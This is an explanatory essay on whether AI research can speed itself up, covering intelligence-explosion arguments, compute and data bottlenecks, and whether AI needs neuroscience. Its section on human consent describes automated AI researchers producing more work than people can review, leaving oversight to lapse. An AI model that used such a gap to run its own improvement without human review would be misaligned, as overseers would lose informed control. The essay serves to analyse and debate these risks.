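# Can AI Research Accelerate Itself Without Waiting for Progress in Other Fields?

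## What it means for AI research to accelerate itself

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. Until the early 2020s, people did nearly all of it. Since then, AI systems have taken on a growing share of the work at the companies that build the most capable models. They write code, run experiments and have begun to propose experiments of their own. This creates a loop in which better AI speeds up AI R&D, which then yields better AI sooner. It is an open question whether this loop can carry AI past human ability on its own or must wait for something from outside, such as a science of the brain, more computer chips, new data, human judgement or economic growth.

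### From one model to the next

Suppose a researcher at an AI company suspects that a model would get better at mathematics if it saw its training examples in a different order. Somebody has to write the code, collect the examples, train a few small models with the change and a few without it, watch the runs for faults, and compare the scores. Many such ideas fail. Those that work are used to train the next large model, which may take months. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into four stages: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results.

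AI can take part in every stage of AI research, though not equally well. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score higher on benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), and sometimes did better than human experts. Designing an experiment largely means writing and debugging code and preparing data, and AI systems now do much of both. Experiments that run on thousands of machines can fail in obscure ways. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave the problem to Claude, the company's AI model. Claude tried one setting after another and found the debugging flag responsible within about two hours, a job that would normally take two or three days. AI systems also graph the results and look for patterns across runs.

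People still choose the direction of AI research. Anthropic judged that Claude could match or outperform skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still lagged far behind them in choosing goals. It lacked what is usually called research taste, meaning judgement about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust. People also review what AI produces. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became a bottleneck, which is an input or step that limits the pace of the whole process when everything else speeds up. If AI cut nine tenths of a project's duration to nothing and the last tenth continued at its old speed, the project would finish ten times sooner, and further improvement in the AI could not raise that limit.

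AI research also uses computing power, or compute. Experimental compute is used to test ideas, training compute to do a model's final training, and inference compute to run existing models, including any that work as researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used only about 10% of its R&D compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

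How much a shortage of one input matters depends on whether another input can replace it. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, as when researchers design experiments that need fewer chips. They are complements if a shortage of one limits what more of the other can achieve. For example, a thousand extra researchers would add little if they had no chips to test their ideas on.

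AI models can improve through more hardware or better software, and software interests theorists most because improving it doesn't require building factories. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the non-profit research group Forethought, counts nearly everything except the chips as software: the model's structure, the training method, the techniques for getting good data, and the programs that let a model use tools. In the software feedback loop, better AI speeds up the improvement of AI software, which yields better AI, while the amount of hardware stays fixed. One measure of progress is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the training compute needed to reach a given capability halves. By a simple version of this measure from Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms reduced the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2,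 a 2019 OpenAI model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

### Good's argument and a later phrase

The idea goes back to at least 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, it could design still better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, 2026).

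The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, used it in the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which defined a "seed AI" as one designed for "self-understanding, self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement". Cunningham and colleagues credit Yudkowsky with popularizing the phrase and think it plausibly began there. His essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008) predicted that a process good at improving other processes, once turned on itself, would either stall or take off, with almost no chance of progress at anything like a human pace.

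Writers have since used the phrase for different things. Anthropic reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. The 2026 paper from Forethought also applies it to cases in which humans still do almost all of the work, and to cases in which the gains quickly taper off. These uses share the idea that AI systems design and train their successors, which then do the same. That idea doesn't specify how fast the process goes or whether it speeds up.

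### Help, automation, acceleration, explosion

Arguments about self-improving AI often conflate four claims. The most modest is that AI helps with AI R&D, which is plainly true. Full automation is a much larger step and requires a human-level AI researcher, meaning an AI system that can do all the work of a human AI researcher at no greater cost. Even with such a system available, a company might keep employing people because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, regulation or slow adoption can hold back automation that is technically possible.

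Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers or chips. An intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration that takes AI far past human ability in a short time. In mathematical models, "explosion" has a stricter meaning, in which capability grows without bound in finite time.

An imaginary company shows why none of these guarantees the next. Its AI writes all the code, but people choose every experiment because no model has learned to choose well. The AI is a great help, but full automation may still never come. If the AI did learn to choose well, it could do all the R&D, and progress could still slow down. Suppose the company has a fixed stock of chips and the AI doubles the efficiency of the company's AI in the first year. The same chips can then do twice as much research. But if each doubling takes three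 times as much research as the last, the second will take a year and a half and the third more than two years.

If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as much research as the one before, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven, so progress speeds up without any new chips. Even then, the explosion that Good said would "unquestionably" happen need not follow. The improvements might run out after a few rounds. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already runs at 50% efficiency and so can improve at most twofold. Each generation of AI might also take some minimum time to build, such as a month. Forethought shows that growth could then keep accelerating, with each generation a bigger leap than the last, but capability would still be finite at any given date because only finitely many generations could be built by then.

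The four need not arrive in order, either. In Cunningham and colleagues' basic model, a fixed number of human researchers keep working throughout, and acceleration begins once the feedback is strong enough, so partial automation could suffice.

The imaginary company slowed down because of diminishing returns, meaning that each further improvement takes more research effort than the last. Economists describe the strength of such effects with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed, so if 1% more research effort made progress 0.5% faster, the elasticity would be 0.5. The elasticities along a loop determine whether it fades or accelerates, with an exact threshold between the two. Estimating them for AI also requires a scale for capability, which is difficult to choose. A common choice is the research institute Epoch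 AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number per model.

### What the loop might have to wait for

The possible outside constraints fall into four kinds, and they differ in whether better AI could remove them.

AI research might have to wait for knowledge from other sciences. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, held that designing the first such machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, of human thought, or of both. If that were still true, AI R&D could go no faster at this critical point than neuroscience or psychology. A missing idea within AI would not require waiting for another field. Anthropic allows that great research judgement may be out of reach for the architecture that all current frontier models use, and that a new one might be needed. But the search for a new architecture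 is itself AI R&D, so self-accelerating AI research could work on the problem.

AI research also depends on physical inputs. Chips have to be manufactured, and data centres need electricity and fast connections between machines. Better software can get more out of existing hardware, but how much more is disputed, and even people who take a software-driven explosion seriously consider limited hardware a grave difficulty. In *When AI starts writing itself*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, Tom Davidson, one of the two researchers behind Forethought's 2025 analysis, called limited compute "the strongest objection" to such an explosion.

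The loop might also run short of information from the world. Princeton professor Arvind Narayanan argues, as Transformer reports, that an AI model can reason flawlessly and still make no progress because it lacks facts it could learn only by observation. Davidson replies that AI R&D is a special case because the most relevant data are examples of how people do AI research, which the laboratories produce themselves. Both can be right, because in a model by Cunningham and colleagues, the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms can accelerate while the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy lag for lack of data. The missing data would then limit the loop itself less than the usefulness of the resulting AI outside the laboratory.

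The last two items are human work and human consent, which are easy to confuse. The work includes choosing experiments and checking results, and a sufficiently good AI system might take it over. Consent is people's decision to let the process go on, which more capable AI does not supply. A government can forbid a training run, and a company can refuse to start one until its staff understand the previous one. Chan and colleagues describe oversight of AI R&D as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it, and they warn that automated researchers could produce more code, experiments and decisions than people can review. A company in that position has to choose whether to slow down or stop checking, so any slowdown would come from its decision rather than from a technical limit.

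### Why AI research may wait less than drug research

Most experiments in AI R&D run on computers. A researcher changes a program, runs it and reads a score, and an AI system can do each of these steps without handling anything physical. Many copies of the system can work in parallel, around the clock, as long as there is compute to run them. Drug research is slower because a chemist has to make a compound, give it to living bodies and wait for the effects. Anthropic observes that more intelligence cannot shorten the wait to learn what a drug does over decades of use.

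The experiments can also get faster as the field advances. Forethought's 2025 analysis notes that better algorithms have in the past made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so success in one round can shorten the next. In medicine, by contrast, a successful trial does not make patients respond sooner in the next one. Day-to-day AI research also suits automation. According to Anthropic, ideas that change the whole field arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again.

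The advantage is uneven, however, because some results are much easier to check than others. If an AI system rewrites a program to run faster, researchers can confirm the improvement in minutes by timing the program and running a few correctness tests. A new model architecture may look good in small trials but disappoint at full size, and finding out can take a large and expensive training run. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, and they think progress will probably come in spurts that stall when the parts AI cannot yet speed up become the bottleneck. Some checks also require evidence from outside the computer. Testing whether a model gives good advice to a doctor over months of practice means following patients, which takes roughly as long as other medical research.

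## How human-level AI researchers could build AI beyond human level

An AI system that only equals a human researcher could still help build one that surpasses people, since engineers often make things that outperform them. Nobody who worked on AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, could have beaten it. The program learned only by playing against itself, and after three days it was far stronger than any human player. AI researchers also make AI more capable every year without becoming more intelligent themselves. If many AI systems of equal ability joined them, this progress should be faster. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue that AI no better than people at AI research could plausibly still speed it up. Companies could run more copies of it, and run them faster, until some other resource ran short.

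### Copies, speed and shared improvements

Training a human researcher takes years, but a company can copy an AI researcher as soon as it has the chips to run the copy, which starts with everything the original has learned. Genewein and colleagues illustrate the difference with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping up that pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. A company that wanted 20 times as many AI researchers could have them within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks by installing more. Genewein and colleagues also estimate that better chips and algorithms cut the computing cost of running a given AI system at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a company that waited a little over two years could run 18 times as many AI researchers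 on the same budget.

It is less clear whether a thousand copies of one AI researcher would be worth a thousand people. An online reader of Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), which defends the idea of an intelligence explosion, objected that human researchers bring different training and ideas, while AI copies are identical. Kirk-Giannini replied by imagining copies of a star researcher called Ava. The copies would begin with the same ideas but could retrain and develop new ones, whereas a company that hired more people would have to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The reader agreed that a few Avas would add output roughly in proportion to their number, but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to share all of Ava's blind spots.

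Large groups of people can also work together badly. The chess champion Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of players who coordinated their moves in an online forum. Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), suspected that they lost because human speech is slow. AI copies can exchange far more information than people can in conversation, but Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much near-identical models gain from working together.

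Faster thinking avoids part of this problem, because a researcher who thinks ten times faster doesn't have to coordinate with nine others. But faster thinkers still have to wait for experimental results. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster but who could use only computers and couldn't run new physics or biology experiments. He guessed that progress might then go 50 times faster, with researchers choosing smaller experiments to avoid long waits. He also guessed that computers 1,000 times faster, used by researchers thinking at normal speed, would speed up progress by at most a factor of five.

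AI systems that design computer processors could speed up their own work by running on the faster processors they design. The philosopher David Chalmers describes an old version of this idea in *The Singularity* (2010). Suppose each doubling of processor speed takes two years of work as the designers experience it. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the one after that takes six months, so infinitely many would fit into four years. Physical limits would stop the doublings at some point, and the designers would also have to wait for factories to make each new chip.

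Small improvements in quality matter because every copy can have them at once. When a human researcher finds a better way to debug a training run, colleagues pick it up slowly, by talking and practising, but a company can update an AI model once and run the new version everywhere. If an update makes each of a company's 100,000 AI researchers 5% more productive, the company gains the equivalent of 5,000 more. Identical models can also pool what they learn in training by averaging the adjustments to their internal settings. Genewein and colleagues caution that a record of someone else's decisions may not be enough to teach a system how to make such decisions itself.

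### What a thousandfold increase would do

Suppose a laboratory acquires 100 times as many researchers and each thinks ten times faster. Its research labour has risen 1,000-fold. Discoveries won't come 1,000 times faster, because many of the researchers will try the same ideas and some will find what others have just found. A simple way to allow for this is to assume that the rate of discovery grows as the square root of labour:

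rate of discovery ∝ (research labour)^0.5

The square root of 1,000 is about 32, so if nothing else ran short, the laboratory would make a year's worth of discoveries in less than 12 days.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed exponent of 0.5. With an exponent of 0.3, the same labour would speed up discovery only eightfold, and with 0.8, about 250-fold. Yudkowsky's guess of a 50-fold speedup corresponds to an exponent of roughly 0.57. The estimate also assumes that nothing else runs short, which is a demanding condition. If the laboratory's stock of chips stayed fixed, each unit of labour would have at most a thousandth of the experimental compute it had before.

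The calculation shows how fast the research would go, but not whether it would succeed. If human researchers would have needed another 30 years to build AI that surpassed them, researchers working 32 times faster would need about one year. Working faster wouldn't help if there were no way to build such AI, or if this kind of research couldn't find one.

### Four routes past human level

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes to AI beyond human level, which can run in parallel. They use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system about as capable as the median person at most mental tasks, and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for one that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything. By their standard, an ASI would have to beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and do so in perhaps a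 tenth of the time.

One route is to keep scaling up models, data and compute. This has worked well so far, but Genewein and colleagues warn against assuming that more compute automatically means more intelligence. Even in chess, a program that just searches more moves does poorly without good shortcuts for choosing which moves to examine. Another route is a change of paradigm, such as a new kind of network or a new way of training it, which Genewein and colleagues consider nearly impossible to forecast.

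A third route is to combine many human-level AI systems into a large organisation, without improving any individual system. A research institute can solve problems that its most brilliant member could not solve alone, and an organisation of AI systems might do the same on a greater scale. Its managers could, almost literally, talk to every employee. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, and find it hard to argue that such a collective would not count as superintelligent. It is unclear whether anyone could afford the hardware and how well the systems would cooperate.

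The remaining route is recursive improvement, which Genewein and colleagues divide into three mechanisms by analogy with human history. AI systems can improve the code and designs of their successors, much as genetic evolution changed the brain. They can also produce data, proofs and tools that later systems learn from, which resembles culture. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, became superhuman this way, by learning from the results of its own searches while its design stayed fixed. Finally, AI systems can specialise, which frees resources for further specialisation. Even with plenty of physics books, Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had had to farm or hunt for his food. People have improved mostly through culture and specialisation because their genes change slowly. AI systems can rewrite their own code and designs quickly, so the first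 mechanism may matter much more for them.

Genewein and colleagues think recursive improvement could take off or could stall early, for example because nobody can devise good enough tests for systems that are already better than people.

### Chalmers's argument

A list of routes doesn't establish that any of them leads far. Chalmers tried to show that one would, by turning Good's short argument of 1965 into explicit premises. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

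1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. Chalmers qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", which covers disasters, unwillingness to continue and deliberate prevention. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so the conclusion could be true without anything happening quickly enough to be called an "explosion".

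For the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine and that people should eventually be able to simulate it. He added that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

The second premise is that human-level AI will lead to AI beyond human level, and whether it holds depends on how the first human-level AI is built. Chalmers distinguished methods that people can extend from methods that they can't. Reproduction creates human-level minds, but parents can't create more intelligent ones by getting better at it. Brain simulation might have the same limitation, since a perfect copy of an average brain would still be average. Researchers can extend machine learning by improving the learning algorithm or training for longer. Today's leading AI systems all come from machine learning, so if one of them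 reached human level, Chalmers's reasoning implies that researchers could extend the same method to surpass it. They couldn't if human intelligence happened to be the limit of what people can create, but Chalmers saw little reason to believe in such a coincidence.

The third premise carries most of the weight. It relies on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that people build a system 10% more intelligent than themselves. By the thesis, that system can build one at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on, so that after n generations

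intelligence ≥ 1.1^n × the human level.

If each generation improves on the last by 10%, it takes 49 generations to reach 100 times the human level. If the thesis fails and each gain is half the size of the one before, 10% is followed by 5% and then 2.5%. The generations can continue forever, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Walsh (2016) also argued in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that an AI system might improve itself endlessly and still stay below a fixed ceiling.

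Chalmers himself called the thesis the "most crucial assumption" in the argument and thought opponents would do best to attack it. He also pointed out that it only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

Another of Walsh's objections, which Yampolskiy quotes in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), is that being good at a task differs from being able to get better at it. A brilliant chess player, for example, may be a poor chess teacher. Chalmers had partly answered this by restating the argument without the word "intelligence", so that it requires only some ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. The objection has less force against a human-level AI researcher, which can by definition do the work of improving AI, but the link to other abilities still needs evidence.

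### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Chalmers offered little evidence for the proportionality thesis. His main example was Alan Turing, whose design ability he considered only slightly above average. Turing's work led to the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objected that this is one observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Chalmers also conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing machines. An intelligence explosion would require growth to stay rapid while intelligence rose by orders of magnitude. Thorstad compares the assumption that it would with a 1960 model of world population, which fitted past growth well but predicted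 an infinite number of people by 2026.

Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt. One is the general principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. The others are that ideas get harder to find, that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, that energy, money and the laws of physics set limits, and that intelligence has grown much more slowly than computing power.

Evidence from several fields suggests that ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad likens research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. Replacing people with AI would provide better researchers,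 but the remaining ideas would be just as hard to find.

Genewein and colleagues accept that research gets harder but doubt that this will slow AI much. Chip research became 18 times harder over more than 40 years, while a company might increase its number of AI researchers by the same factor in weeks. This is a good answer to the historical comparison, in which the supply of researchers could grow only slowly, but it is incomplete because difficulty would also rise faster if AI researchers used up the easy discoveries faster. Whether research effort or difficulty would grow more quickly is a quantitative question that an analogy can't settle.

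Thorstad's evidence on intelligence and computing power is weaker than it looks. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and Thorstad doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in compute produced only linear gains in Elo rating, the standard measure of a player's strength. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is exponential growth in the odds. Chalmers had already noticed that the same progress can look explosive on one scale of intelligence and modest on another. The chess results support Thorstad only if Elo points are the right unit, and he gives no reason to think they are. They don't support Chalmers either, because that would require a reason to prefer odds.

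Other philosophers have replied by defending a weaker version of the hypothesis. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson argue that this version is much easier to defend than the strong one and nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a philosophical review of the debate, reaches a similar position. It rates the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI systems can do by enough to matter for safety.

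Thorstad disputes the claim that AI capabilities will keep growing through many orders of magnitude. He allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or jump" beyond current knowledge. His objections therefore count heavily against a rapid climb to AI that exceeds people as much as people exceed mice, but much less against human-level AI researchers building systems somewhat better than any person.

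### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, raised a different objection in "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", the 2017 essay that Yudkowsky was answering. Chollet held that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, tools and a culture. A clever person raised in the jungle, he wrote, is "but a hairless ape". On this view, improving only the brain would be like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt while every other machine runs at the old pace. Chollet also argued that no individual human can build an AI more intelligent than themselves. He expected civilisation to do it, through the work of countless people over a long time, and saw no reason why a single AI should do better than a single person.

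Yudkowsky agreed that a mind needs some experience of its environment but denied that it must need a lot. People had built up their knowledge of Go over generations, and AlphaGo Zero overtook them in three days. He also thought Chollet's reasoning would rule out too much. Chimpanzees depend on their environment too, so someone who had studied only chimpanzees might have concluded that no animal could ever walk on the Moon. Chollet also claimed that self-improving systems progress roughly in a straight line, and Yudkowsky replied that the world economy has grown exponentially.

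The comparison with chimpanzees shows that dependence on an environment sets no particular ceiling, but the replies based on Go and the world economy are weaker. Go is an unusually easy case because its rules are exact and a computer can play millions of games and determine immediately who won. Nobody has a perfect simulator for how a new training method will behave at full scale. The world economy is a doubtful parallel for a loop with fixed inputs, since its workforce and stock of machines grew along with its output.

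Chollet's objection works best against a machine that rewrites itself in isolation. Human-level AI researchers would work in existing laboratories, with the same papers, code and computers as their human colleagues, and thousands of them could divide the work. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) distinguishes an individual's intelligence from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems that includes the use of technology. AI researchers would inherit the techne of the people who built them. To keep improving it, they would still need better tools and new information, and Chollet is right that more intelligence doesn't automatically supply these.

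### Small steps or a new idea

The argument so far assumes that AI researchers could do whatever kind of work leads past human level. Anthropic's case for this, an essay published in June 2026, rests on its view that most AI progress comes from routine scaling and fixing. Its examples of the rare exceptions are the Transformer (the network design behind current frontier models) and mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of their network for each piece of text). Jack Clark, who co-wrote the essay, said in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) that the company saw signs "that AI progress is going to speed up in coming years".

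Anthropic thinks progress would accelerate even if its model Claude never learned to choose research directions well. In its essay, the company supposes that choosing directions makes up a single-digit percentage of the work and that Claude does the rest. If choosing directions were 5% of the work and Claude's part took no time, research could go at most 20 times faster, which is less than the 32-fold gain in the earlier example.

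Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but there is also outside evidence that small steps add up. According to Genewein and colleagues, the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, has fallen about threefold a year. They attribute such gains much more to many incremental changes than to a few breakthroughs. However, these measurements track how efficiently researchers can match an existing level of performance, not whether they can reach a new one.

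The opposing view is that small improvements won't be enough for AI to surpass people. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a June 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that current systems probably need several more breakthroughs before they could run their own improvement. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that the standard recipe, in which a company trains a large model and then freezes it, won't reach human level without additions. The missing abilities include learning continually from experience and making reliable decisions over long periods. Many researchers are trying to add these to existing systems, and Genewein and colleagues think the recipe may evolve smoothly into something adequate, though they don't rule out that some problems will require replacing it.

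The deepest version of this worry in their report is the "abstraction barrier", an idea from co-author Alexander Lerchner. Current models learn mainly from concepts that people have already put into words. Suppose someone trained a modern model on just as much text, but with no science from Newton onward. Lerchner and his co-authors think it highly improbable that the model would arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the concept of universal gravitation. If AI can only recombine human concepts, a single system might stay near human level, and going further would require large collectives of systems or a new way of learning directly from the world.

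The report also mentions AI results that complicate this picture. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes how AI used a machine-checked proof in October 2026 to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. In November, an AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers, and human experts have since gone through the proof, according to Scott Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026). Both results settled questions that experts had failed to answer for years, but people had already posed those questions in terms that people had invented, so the results don't show that AI can supply a missing concept.

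Chalmers described a similar problem as a climber who always walks uphill and gets stuck on a minor peak. He thought this unlikely for AI because designs can vary in so many ways that some change will usually improve them, and because designers can also jump to a promising design that is very different. If AI researchers can make such jumps, even a necessary breakthrough might cause only a short delay. For example, if human researchers would find the missing idea in five years, AI researchers searching 32 times faster would find it in about two months. That estimate fails if the idea depends on an observation that nobody has yet made, or on a kind of judgement that the AI researchers all lack, since running more copies of them would not supply it.

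## Whether AI progress depends on understanding the brain

The human brain can do everything an AI researcher has to do, so it is a natural place to look for what AI still lacks. If Good was right that an ultraintelligent machine requires a better understanding of the brain, AI research has to wait for neuroscience. Neuroscience experiments need living animals and thin slices of tissue, and they usually take much longer than running a program.

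### The complexity brake

The best-known version of this argument is *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), by Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and later founded a brain research institute, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves. They were responding to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to far surpass human intelligence by about 2045, largely because computing power was growing exponentially.

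Allen and Greaves argued that faster hardware only runs today's software faster. Superhuman AI would also need much better software, which they thought nobody could write without first understanding the foundations of human cognition. Neuroscience had barely begun to supply that understanding, and they saw no reason to expect it on an exponential schedule, because discoveries about the brain come irregularly and some overturn what researchers thought they had settled. They also expected the work to get harder, since each finding about a natural system reveals more that needs explaining. They called this the "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more".

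Research on a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, shows how slow progress in neuroscience could hold back AI research that depended on it. The worm has only 300 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. The map doesn't capture all communication between the neurons, because they also signal by releasing small molecules called neuropeptides. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have now matched 461 pairs of peptides and receptors. Another team measured how signals pass between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head and found that they often travel differently from what the wiring predicts.

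Allen and Greaves did consider approaches that don't depend on neuroscience. *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015), AI Impacts' outline of their argument, lists three possible sources of the software: a detailed understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent that people build from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045, the last because AI research seemed far from achieving it and faced its own complexity brake.

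### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2011) answered a week later in *Kurzweil responds*. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post, reprints long passages from both sides. Kurzweil compared technology to a gas, whose overall behaviour is highly predictable even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. In the same way, many unpredictable projects can add up to a steady trend. The comparison fits the falling price of computing well, but it doesn't show that knowledge of the brain follows such a trend, which was the point in dispute.

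Kurzweil took Allen to be claiming that every structure in the brain is unique. His better argument against this was that the genome is too small to hold such a design. That design would fill hundreds of trillions of bytes, but the genome's three billion or so letters fit into 800 megabytes, and Kurzweil estimated that the brain's design takes up only tens of millions of bytes. Since the brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections, most of it must consist of repeated patterns.

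The biologist PZ Myers had attacked this reasoning a year earlier in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010). Myers agreed that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, repeats similar elements, but argued that each of its pyramidal neurons is also "as unique as a snowflake" and that the differences matter even though the genome doesn't specify them.

Both can be right, because the genome is a recipe and Myers was describing the finished brain. Modern AI is similar. A team of engineers can read the code that trains a large model, but the finished model has on the order of a trillion adjustable numbers, or parameters (Schons, 2026, *Building Brains on a Computer*). No engineer chose those numbers one by one, and nobody can explain most of them. So people can build something very complicated without understanding the result, as long as the recipe is simple enough.

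A short recipe may still be hard to find. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find the one for the brain, and the genome works only inside a living cell that can read it. The blogger who reprinted the exchange thought Kurzweil was assuming that hard problems would be solved because earlier ones had been.

### Three routes to capable AI

Each of the three possible routes to the software requires something different from neuroscience. The first is to understand the brain and then write software that works on the same principles. This requires a theory of how neurons produce reasoning, memory and judgement, which neuroscience doesn't have.

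The second route is to copy the brain. *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (Cannon, 2011) argues that this requires no understanding, because people can scan and model a system without knowing how it works. Allen and Greaves had anticipated this argument. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports their analogy that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate how the bird flies. The results from the worm support Allen and Greaves. Copying a brain requires no theory of thought, but it does require knowing how each kind of neuron responds to signals and how the connections change with experience.

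The third route is to build something that works, by whatever means. It needs nothing from neuroscience except perhaps some hints. Aeroplanes, for example, have wings like birds but don't flap them. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* parodies the demand for biological detail by imagining a sceptic of flying machines who worries that a diagram of bones, muscles and wing surfaces might be too coarse to model a bird accurately. The diagram may well be too coarse for that, but engineers can build a flying machine without an accurate model of a bird.

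AI developers took the third route without first having a theory of human cognition, and it worked far better than Allen and Greaves expected. One of their examples of what AI couldn't do was infer that a tightrope walker must have an excellent sense of balance. A commenter in *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, a forum discussion of the article, thought that once AI could do this, AI as capable as people was "likely not to be far off". Language models now draw such inferences easily. By late 2026, AI had also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture.

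The failed premise was that people must understand cognition before they can create software that performs cognitive tasks. That would be true if programmers had to write every rule by hand. In machine learning, they write a procedure that adjusts a model until its answers improve, and the model acquires abilities that they can't fully explain. Machine learning also weakened the argument's first step, because developers can use a faster computer to train a larger model, which is better software, as well as to run old software faster.

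Allen and Greaves were right that neuroscience would remain slow and that copying a brain would be difficult. Their complexity brake resembles the diminishing returns that may slow AI research, but those wouldn't make AI research wait for neuroscience. Their conclusion about 2045 is still untested. Their premise that AI progress depends on understanding the brain has failed so far, but it could still hold for the abilities AI lacks.

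### What AI has taken from neuroscience

AI has borrowed from brain research before. Demis Hassabis, a DeepMind co-founder who trained as a neuroscientist, and three colleagues reviewed this history in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017) and argued for closer ties between the fields. The first idea AI borrowed was the artificial neuron, which the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described in 1943 as a simple unit that adds up its inputs and switches on if the total passes a threshold. Neural networks still consist of units that add up weighted inputs, although most no longer switch fully on or off.

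Image recognition drew more specifically on brain research. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that responded to edges in one small patch of the visual field, and others that responded to the same edge over a wider area. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in a computer model in 1980. The convolutional networks that followed apply the same small detector across the whole image, so a network that learns to spot an edge in one corner can spot it anywhere. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system, was a convolutional network.

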